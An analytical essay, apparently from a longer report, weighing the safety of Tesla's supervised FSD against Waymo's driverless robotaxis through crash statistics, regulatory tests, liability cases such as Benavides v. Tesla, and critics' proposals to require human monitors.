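In the United States, FSD costs $99 a month. Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, likened this to having a personal chauffeur for about $3.33 a day. The customer has already paid for the car, its cameras and its computer, so adding a user costs Tesla little more than supplying the software. Waymo has to pay for every car it adds, including the lidar and radar, and then clean, charge and maintain the car.

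In June 2026 Elluswamy said that 1.3 million vehicles worldwide had FSD, against 3,871 cars in Waymo's fleet that month. Teslas drive 4.39 billion miles a year on FSD, or roughly 3,400 per car, while each Waymo car drives about 54,000, around 16 times as many. Tesla's lead in total miles is therefore about 20 to 1, much smaller than its lead in vehicles. At 3,400 miles a year, the subscription costs a typical Tesla owner around 35 cents a mile on top of the cost of the car.

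Even Tesla's FSD accounts for at most about one in 700 of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. It would have to be used in many more cars to noticeably reduce road deaths, even if it were as safe as Tesla claims. Tesla's estimate that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year assumes that every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, becomes a Tesla that uses it.

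If holding back a life-saving system is wrong, it is hard to see why Tesla should reserve one for people who pay every month. In January 2026 the company announced that new cars would no longer include Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. The next month it stopped selling FSD for a one-off payment, so customers could only subscribe, and Musk has said the price will rise as the software improves. Tesla does include automatic emergency braking, and owners keep it even when the company suspends their access to FSD.

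### What NHTSA's 2026 tests cover

In May 2026 the Model Y became the first vehicle to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance benchmark. It passed four new tests as well as the agency's four original ones. The result applies to 2026 cars built on or after November 12, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*.

| Function | What it does | Test |
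|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian automatic emergency braking | Brakes for a person in the car's path | New |
| Lane keeping assistance | Steers back if the car drifts out of its lane | New |
| Blind spot warning | Warns of a vehicle the driver may not see | New |
| Blind spot intervention | Acts to prevent a collision with that vehicle | New |
| Forward collision warning | Warns that the car is about to hit something ahead | Original |
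| Crash imminent braking | Brakes if the driver does not | Original |
| Dynamic brake support | Adds force if the driver brakes too gently | Original |
| Lane departure warning | Warns that the car is leaving its lane | Original |

None of these eight tests evaluates FSD. A car can pass them all without being able to stop at a red light or turn left across traffic. NHTSA also did not assess how well the cabin camera detects an inattentive driver. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* credits Tesla with real progress but notes that the tests cover the basics.

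The result supports the idea that software can catch a person's mistakes. In all eight functions, however, the person drives and the system helps in an emergency, so the tests are not evidence for or against Waymo's objection to having a person watch while the system drives.

### The name, the forecasts and overtrust

The name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) suggests that the car drives itself. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. In December 2025, a California judge found that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, a ruling Senator Markey's office cited in a letter about Tesla's safety claims. Germany's transport ministry also called the FSD name misleading, and by October 2026 Tesla had renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Lambert found that the new German page was otherwise mostly a translation of the American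 one, which still uses the old name.

Musk's forecasts reinforce the impression. The million robotaxis he predicted for 2020 did not appear. In July 2025, when the robotaxi service was operating in part of one city, he said it would reach half the US population by the end of the year. In April 2026 he conceded that cars with the computer Tesla began fitting in 2019 could not drive unsupervised, despite the company's earlier promises. An owner who has heard for years that full autonomy is months away may reasonably think supervision is now a formality.

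Some Tesla owners behave as if FSD needed no supervision. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports dozens of cases of drivers falling asleep in the United States and Canada. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes videos that owners have posted of themselves sleeping, gaming or watching television while FSD drives. Dozens of cases among more than a million cars don't establish how often this happens, and some of these people might have dozed off in an ordinary car too, but the cases show that drivers can get past the monitoring.

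Tesla also promotes FSD to older people. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses the system to visit her family. Help with steering and braking could be valuable to someone whose driving is getting worse. But Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems also make a person "a poor backup for the software".

Tesla replies that it is clear with customers about what the product is. Its support page states that FSD does not make the car autonomous or replace the driver, and warns, "Do not become complacent." In 2016 Musk wrote that Tesla called Autopilot "beta" partly to reduce complacency. These warnings are less convincing when the chief executive tells a customer that he can text. Disclaimers also don't always protect the company in court. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding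 Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash, a verdict that Tesla has appealed.

Tesla's better reply is its crash figures, which include customers who text, doze or trust the car too much. If people still crash less often with FSD than without it, overtrust has not cancelled the benefit. That conclusion depends on comparing like with like, and most of the traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters said the company had not done this.

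## The critics' case: keep a human in the car until there is more proof

Some engineers, lawyers, unions and crash victims dispute Waymo's and Tesla's claims that their technology does enough good to justify its risks, and a few want the law to require a person in every robotaxi. These critics do not necessarily side with Tesla. One of the best known is Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress that driver assistance is a convenience feature that does not contribute to safety.

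### The charge of avoidable risk

A robotaxi company could keep a safety driver in every car, but removing that person saves wages and lets the fleet grow faster. If a driverless car then hurts someone in a crash that a safety driver would have prevented, the decision that saved the company money also led to the injury. This criticism applies to Waymo's driverless service and to Tesla's robotaxis that run with no employee in the car.

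Critics have mostly made only parts of this argument. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, says that a company that cuts human involvement enough might become profitable, but one that cuts too much might not survive a high-profile crash. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, accuses robotaxi companies of "needlessly imposing costs on others" and cleaning up afterwards. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to exposing today's road users to extra danger to make tomorrow's safer. They call this ethically controversial, but their criteria for acceptable safety do not include a person in every car. However, TTD (2026), which represents transport unions in Washington, told the Senate that qualified operators must stay aboard every vehicle used for public transportation, because automated vehicles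 will at some point malfunction.

Whether the risk is unreasonable depends partly on the cost of avoiding it. Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles per hour, so supervision costs $2 a mile. Suppose also that the car alone would have serious crashes at the human rate in Waymo's cities, 0.21 per million miles, and that the safety driver would prevent half of them. Supervising a million miles would then cost $2 million and prevent about 0.1 serious crashes, or roughly $19 million per crash prevented. If the car were ten times as dangerous, that figure would fall to $1.9 million. The critics' case is therefore much stronger against a new system, or one entering unfamiliar conditions, than against one that already drives well.

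The critics' case also requires evidence that a safety driver would have made a difference. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in the Los Angeles area, causing minor injuries. A Waymo executive said the company's analysis showed that its software responded faster than an always-attentive human would have, according to The Washington Times (2026). If that is right, a safety driver's reactions would not have helped, although a cautious person might already have been driving more slowly.

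### Road users who did not agree to take part

Waymo passengers and Tesla owners who switch on FSD choose to use the technology, but the cyclist in the next lane has no say. Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, told California senators in March 2026 that the state's people had been "guinea pigs" for the self-driving industry (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation*, 2026). At the same hearing, Dillon Angulo, who was badly hurt when a Tesla on Autopilot crashed, said the public and Tesla's own customers had been "unwilling participants" in the company's testing.

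Passengers may not be giving informed consent either. *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) argues that people can hardly consent to using these vehicles without independent, reliable information about their safety.

One reply is that ordinary traffic also imposes risk without consent, since pedestrians aren't asked before a 17-year-old gets a driving licence. Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told the US Senate that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia. He blamed the deaths on Americans' general carelessness about road safety, not on their caution about automated driving.

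Still, ordinary drivers mostly impose similar risks on one another, under licensing rules that elected governments set. With a robotaxi, the company earns the money and has a large say in when the car is ready. Koopman and Widen point out that the United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle goes on the road, and that manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards. California does require permits, so the public there has given a kind of collective consent through its regulators.

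Cyclists have little reason to object to a robotaxi that is less dangerous to them than the car it replaces. The objection matters most at launch, when the company predicts that its robotaxis will be less dangerous but nobody has the crash data to check.

### Who bears the risk when the average falls

A robotaxi fleet could reduce total deaths while making some people less safe. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that every car in America becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. He expects the public to reject this outcome even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

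He is probably right about the public, but that doesn't make rejecting the cars the better choice, since 30,000 more people would then die each year. In practice, a company should not use a good average as an excuse to ignore a fixable pattern of harm. Koopman and Widen expect people to object to repeated harm that a company could prevent at reasonable cost, even when total harm is falling.

The concern is more plausible for people outside the car. Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* accepts that automated vehicles could improve overall safety by protecting their occupants, but questions whether people walking, cycling or scooting will benefit too.

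Robotaxis can also have fewer injuries because they carry fewer people. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports Koopman's estimate that they should cause only a third as much harm to occupants as regular taxis. He assumes that a regular taxi carries only its driver half the time and a driver and one passenger the other half, for an average of 1.5 people. A robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half, for an average of 0.5. Even if both vehicles drove equally well, the robotaxi would injure fewer occupants per mile. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether the software is a better driver. Crash records that count pedestrians and cyclists separately are a fairer test of driving skill.

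Zipper adds that a lower crash rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. If automated cars were 20% safer but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but every car in a robotaxi fleet can run the same software, so a bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. Koopman and Widen call this a common cause failure. A power cut or an overloaded phone network could also affect hundreds of cars at once. In December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco intersections when a blackout put out the traffic lights.

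The past record may therefore be a poor guide to the next version. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety data after a major update. Taken literally, this advice would discard much useful evidence, because most of the system may not have changed. Waymo told Zipper that it tests and reviews every major update.

A company with a large fleet would notice a very dangerous fault sooner than a moderate one. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and has 0.21 serious crashes per million miles has about 0.8 serious crashes a week. An update that raised the rate tenfold would cause about eight a week, which the company would soon notice, though several people would already have been hurt. If the rate doubled, to about 1.7 a week, the company could need many weeks to distinguish the change from bad luck.

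This is perhaps the best argument for safety drivers, because thousands of them are unlikely to all miss the same error. Tesla's FSD customers provide the same protection if they are watching. Waymo's practice of releasing updates gradually is cheaper, but it tends to miss rare faults. Ariel Wolf, general counsel of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, described an advantage of shared software at the California hearing. The company can pass what it learns from one car's problem to the entire fleet, while what one human driver learns does not reach millions of others.

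### What would count as enough proof

The demand for more proof is hard to assess unless critics specify what would count as proof. According to Zipper, Koopman has estimated that clear comparisons between Waymo and human drivers will be possible at around 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about eight more years to reach that total. But if safety drivers stayed in the cars until then, Waymo would never accumulate the driverless miles needed for the comparison, because supervised miles can only help predict how often the cars would crash without a safety driver.

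For the demand to be workable, companies must therefore be able to produce the evidence before they remove the driver. Koopman and Widen want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, which require them to analyse hazards and reduce the risks they find. Consumer Reports (2026) told the Senate that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that someone independent should verify their safety claims and incident reports. Independent verification would address a weakness in Waymo's readiness process, which its own employees run. Waymo has had a German firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance, but an audit of one part of the operation does not show that the whole is safe.

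Governments would also need people who can investigate when something goes wrong. ETSC's *Europe’s robotaxi expansion risks lack of safety oversight* (2026) warned in March that commercial robotaxi services were spreading faster than Europe's capacity to investigate crashes. The British government had promised an independent road crash investigation branch, but it was not yet operating.

### Proposals to require a person in the car

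California once required a backup driver in every self-driving test vehicle, as Consumer Watchdog noted when the state was preparing to relax the rule. Some politicians have now proposed a similar requirement for commercial robotaxis in New Jersey, Boston and Minneapolis.

Minneapolis came close to adopting an ordinance that would have put a human monitor in the driver's seat of robotaxis, as KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026) reported. The city council approved it on October 1, 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey announced his veto the next day, according to Longworth's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Frey called it a back-door ban on companies like Waymo and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety". On October 15, seven council members voted to override him, two fewer than they needed. The supporters plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis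 City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Waymo was still testing in Minneapolis with people at the wheel and had no customers there.

Frey's description is fair in business terms. A robotaxi that has to carry an employee costs at least as much to staff as an ordinary taxi, so a permanent rule would remove most of the reason to run one. A temporary rule, tied to a set mileage or an independent review, would be easier to defend as a safety measure.

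Supporters in Minneapolis also said the ordinance would protect thousands of rideshare jobs. A drivers' union similarly argues in its *Robotaxi Open Letter* that policymakers should not threaten local jobs to benefit out-of-state corporations. That concern is legitimate, but it has nothing to do with how well the car drives, since a perfectly safe robotaxi would displace at least as many drivers as a dangerous one.

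The safety and jobs arguments can lead to the same law, but they can be distinguished by what evidence would persuade supporters to repeal it. Someone worried about safety should be willing to drop the requirement for a human monitor once the cars have proved themselves. TTD wants to keep operators because every technology sometimes malfunctions, which will be true however safe the cars become. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, an essay in favour of expanding Waymo, takes the opposite approach to jobs, arguing that proven vehicles should be allowed to spread quickly and displaced workers should be helped directly.

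### Safety drivers fail too

A person at the wheel is useful only if they are paying attention. Ford's engineers routinely fell asleep while testing the company's autonomous vehicles, according to Hackaday's *Tesla Begins Full Self Driving Public Beta* (2020). In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, while its safety driver was distracted. Koopman and Widen argue that poor supervision, demanding working conditions and immature technology set Uber's test drivers up to fail. The driver received supervised probation after a plea deal, while Uber faced no criminal charge.

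A mandatory monitor would have an even duller job in a car that drives well. If the car had serious crashes as often as human drivers do in Waymo's cities, a monitor covering 25,000 miles a year would see one about every 190 years. Smaller mistakes would be more frequent and might keep the monitor alert, but Google's volunteers stopped watching under these conditions. Companies can help monitors stay attentive with short shifts, cameras and a second employee, all of which add to the cost. Safety drivers are probably most useful early on, when the system makes enough mistakes to keep them busy.

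### Whom the law holds responsible

Removing the driver also changes who answers for a crash. With driver assistance, legal responsibility falls first on the person at the wheel. The manufacturer may share the blame if the product was defective or its warnings were inadequate, but the victim has to prove the fault. A driverless car has no one at the wheel, so attention shifts to the company. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded in a joint report that a human driver could no longer be the main person held accountable once vehicles drove themselves, and recommended a new law.

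Wolf told the California senators that a case can be simpler when one company owns, operates and manages the fleet and the court has no human driver's conduct to reconstruct. But American law is less settled than that suggests. A victim can sue over a defective product, but may then need expensive experts to find the fault in the software. Koopman and Widen would also let victims sue for negligence, as they can after an ordinary crash, with the software held to the standard of a careful human driver and the manufacturer liable when it falls short. If the car ran a red light and hit someone, the victim would not need to show which line of code or piece of training data was responsible.

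They also argue that a good overall record should not excuse a particular crash. A person who has saved a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A company could fairly cite its record when seeking permission to operate, but it would still have to compensate anyone its car negligently injured.

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens if a remote assistant's mistake contributes to a crash. The company will say that the assistant was only advising and the car was driving. This should make little difference to the victim as long as the company is responsible for both the assistant and the car.

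### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known case about responsibility for driver assistance began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beside the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing near the Tahoe. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with a brain injury and a shattered pelvis.

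Angulo told the California senators that evidence in the case showed the car had recognised the stop sign, the parked vehicle, the pedestrians and the end of the road, but did not stop or warn McGee in time. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensation at roughly $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay its share, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

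Tesla appealed, and on July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which cited Electrek. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, a limit they say Florida law requires. Because Tesla's share of the compensation is $43 million, the limit would reduce its total from $243 million to about $172 million. They also argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Musk made a similar argument in 2016, when he warned that fear of liability could delay a life-saving product.

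### Whether blaming the driver weakens the maker's incentive

A company has less reason to fix a fault if someone else pays for most of the harm. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and would prevent crashes causing $20 million of harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm would make the repair, but one that expected to pay a third, about $6.7 million, would save money by leaving the fault alone.

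Koopman and Widen call this a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest person absorbs the blame, even if nobody could reasonably have expected that person to prevent the harm. Koopman and Widen cite an early Autopilot trial that Tesla won by blaming the driver, and a fatal crash after which the driver accepted criminal responsibility in a plea deal.

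Punitive damages can restore the incentive. In the Benavides case, Tesla would pay more than the full $129 million of compensation even if the court applied the three-to-one limit. But a large verdict deters a company only to the extent that it expects more such verdicts, and many victims settle or never sue. In 2026, Florida legislators also considered a bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers, but it died in committee.

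Making the manufacturer pay for everything would have a drawback too, since drivers who face no liability have one less reason to watch the road. They still risk their own lives, but that risk did not keep Google's volunteers attentive. It therefore makes sense for drivers and manufacturers to share responsibility while the system depends on a person. The manufacturer's share should be larger when it encourages people to trust the system too much or lets them use it on roads it cannot handle.

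A company whose cars have no driver can still blame a crash on the driver of the other car. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake unexpectedly and are hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars. The driver behind may be legally at fault every time, so the company may have little financial reason to make its cars brake more predictably. Koopman and Widen would therefore judge a fleet on all its crashes as well as on those it caused.

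## How much safer Waymo's driverless cars have proved

Waymo's driverless cars have crashed much less often than people driving on ordinary streets in the same areas. The main studies count every crash the cars are in, whoever was at fault. The size of the difference depends on what counts as a crash and which human drivers the cars are compared with. Deaths are still too rare to support a firm conclusion.

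*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough check on Waymo's safety from outside the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, paid for the study. But it relies on Waymo for mileage and crash reports, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

### What goes into the comparison

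The calculation needs only crash counts and miles driven for Waymo and for human drivers, but making the two sets of figures comparable is hard.

Data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which applies if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. NHTSA then set a minimum for property damage that is closer to the threshold for police reports.

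The order also does not require companies to report their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves and can black out parts of them. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces an October 2026 report with the day and every street name hidden. The form also does not distinguish between a remote employee who advised the car and one who steered it.

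To estimate how often human drivers crash, researchers use state records of police-reported crashes and government estimates of miles driven. They match the areas and years to Waymo's, and leave out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in the years studied. Waymo's own benchmark covers only passenger vehicles. Teoh and colleagues could not separate cars from lorries in the mileage estimates, but passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles.

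NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of about a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes. To account for this, a researcher can add an estimate of the unreported crashes to the human total, or remove from Waymo's total the crashes that a person would not have reported.

Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is like the second figure because it counts only the fleet's own miles. According to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure would make it look far worse than it is.

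### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, so the reports described only 977 incidents. The researchers removed incidents that happened away from public roads, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. They also dropped two with incomplete descriptions. The remaining 736 crashes involved Waymo, General Motors' former robotaxi company Cruise, and several other companies.

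The three researchers used the description of each crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both. Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in the 49.96 million driverless miles they drove in that time, or 1.28 per million miles. People in the same areas had 901,525 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64.

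Chance could have made the count of 64 crashes higher or lower. When events are rare and independent, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, which here is eight. Two standard deviations either way give a range of 48 to 80 crashes. Using a slightly different method, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate 60% to 75% below the human rate. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large, though the range doesn't account for mistakes in judging which crashes to count.

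The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, with a range of 68% to 89%. Waymo's cars had 14, where human drivers would have had about 74. In seven other crashes, the severity of any injury was unknown. If all seven hurt someone, the reduction was 72%.

The results varied by city:

| | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with people |
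|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.555 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Human drivers drove a larger share of their miles in Los Angeles than Waymo did, and a smaller share in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

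The Austin figure is almost no evidence either way. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives it as 4%, and the study's text rounds it to 3%. Waymo had two crashes there in about 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have been expected to have 1.9. Two crashes would be unsurprising whether Waymo's true rate were an eighth of the human rate or more than three times the human rate.

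The San Francisco data are more informative. With 25 crashes, the reduction could be from about 4% to 58%. The comparison probably also understates the reduction, because the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

### How far the choices move the result

Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 gives them a crash rate per mile 83% higher than human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident a person would report gives a rate 88% lower than the human one.

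Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against records of police involvement. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. The researchers took this to mean that their count was, if anything, too high. But the last group is so large that these percentages work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Some of those crashes may have drawn the police only because a robotaxi was involved.

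Another reason for caution is that companies' crash descriptions leave out details. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to the federal reports. Among crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified 46% as not worth reporting because the description never mentioned the police. But even if Teoh and colleagues had missed as many reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate.

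Estimates of the crash rate for human drivers can vary even more. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, about five times as high. Waymo multiplies the number of police-reported injury crashes by nearly 1.5 to allow for unreported injuries. It also weights each part of the city by how much Waymo cars drive there, so the dense centre counts for more than the suburbs. Both adjustments are reasonable, but someone who distrusts them can leave them out.

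Even when compared with the institute's lower benchmarks for human drivers, Waymo's latest injury-crash rates are 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% in Los Angeles, 58% in Phoenix and 63% in Austin. The two sets of figures cover different years, and the comparison is unfair to Waymo because its figures include minor alleged injuries that many people would never report.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found that the cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over their first 7.1 million driverless miles than people would have had. Over 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

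Waymo now updates the comparison on its website. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, more than four-fifths of them driven after the period Teoh and colleagues studied. The table gives approximate totals from Waymo's figures.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% lower |
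| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% lower |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Injury crash with one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |

In September 2026 Waymo used the injury figure to claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The number is the difference between 1,024 and 183 crashes, assuming that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person. The true number could be lower, because the figure depends on the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the difference is about 510 crashes and the reduction is 74% instead of 82%.

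The count of three serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Waymo also had three in December 2025, at 170.7 million miles, so it added none over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. That may be a real improvement, or some recent serious crashes may be missing from the count. If ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 78%.

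Serious crashes have happened since June. In Atlanta in October 2026, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a stopped Waymo car, and two of the speeding car's passengers went to hospital with injuries reported as serious. Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a November crash involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating the crash when he wrote.

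Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell, according to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

### What insurance claims add

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo on a different measure, the number of claims from people who say that a driver, or Waymo, owes them compensation. Claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police, and they reflect who was responsible better than a count of all crashes does.

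In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In the second, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Those rates were 88% and 92% below human drivers' rates.

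Four of the six people who wrote the second Swiss Re study also wrote Waymo's crash studies, so it is not independent. Its result also rests on only two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 25. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be as low as about 70%. The result is still useful because insurance claims are a different kind of record, with different weaknesses, and they point to a reduction similar to the one in the crash studies.

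### Which crashes remain

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected at the human rate. In most of them, another driver hits the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found that, in crashes between two vehicles, the Waymo car hit the vehicle in front only twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. It was hit from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, although the estimate ranges from 65% lower to 3% higher.

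This is fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars don't have twice the human rate of such collisions, as the robotaxis Koopman and Widen imagined did. Waymo's cars may still brake too abruptly, since a car that almost never hits anything else could perhaps avoid more of these crashes too.

Jang compared the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. This doesn't require mileage data, so his comparison covers every company that files federal reports. He worked alone and used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and crashes that involve only one vehicle, made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind,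 while the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

The model agreed with the coded part of the form on the type of crash only 74% of the time, but Jang checked both main findings in other ways. The result for single-vehicle crashes became stronger when he corrected for the model's errors. The result for turning crashes was less certain, because the form does not record which way each vehicle was heading. Comparing the mix of crash types also cannot show that a company is safe, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

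Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had, based on nine crashes where people would have had 65. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19% higher than for people, but they had only three crashes to go on, where people would have had 2.5. Their result is compatible with a rate 62% lower or nearly four times as high. Waymo's figure deserves more weight, even though the company calculated it. It is also some evidence against Cycling UK's doubt that people outside the cars would benefit.

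### Why deaths are harder to judge

None of the driverless Waymo crashes in the institute's study killed anyone. But at the human rate, the cars would have been in only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so even a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none.

A fleet has to drive about 3/*r* miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of fatal crashes is below *r* per mile. If the rate is *r*, the chance of having no fatal crashes in *m* miles is *e* to the power of −*rm*, which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3.

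NHTSA estimated the US rate for 2024 at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the distance 250 million miles if nobody dies. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only about a one in five chance of covering that distance without a death. With one death, it would need nearly 400 million miles to show the same thing.

The national rate is a poor comparison for Waymo because it includes rural roads and freeways. It also counts people killed, while a fleet's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, and one death can involve two or three vehicles. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

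Waymo has driven further than either distance, but not without deaths. At least three people have died in crashes that involved one of its driverless cars:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding Tesla ran into a group of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car. A man in one of the other vehicles died.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car. A second car then hit him and its driver fled.
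- In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

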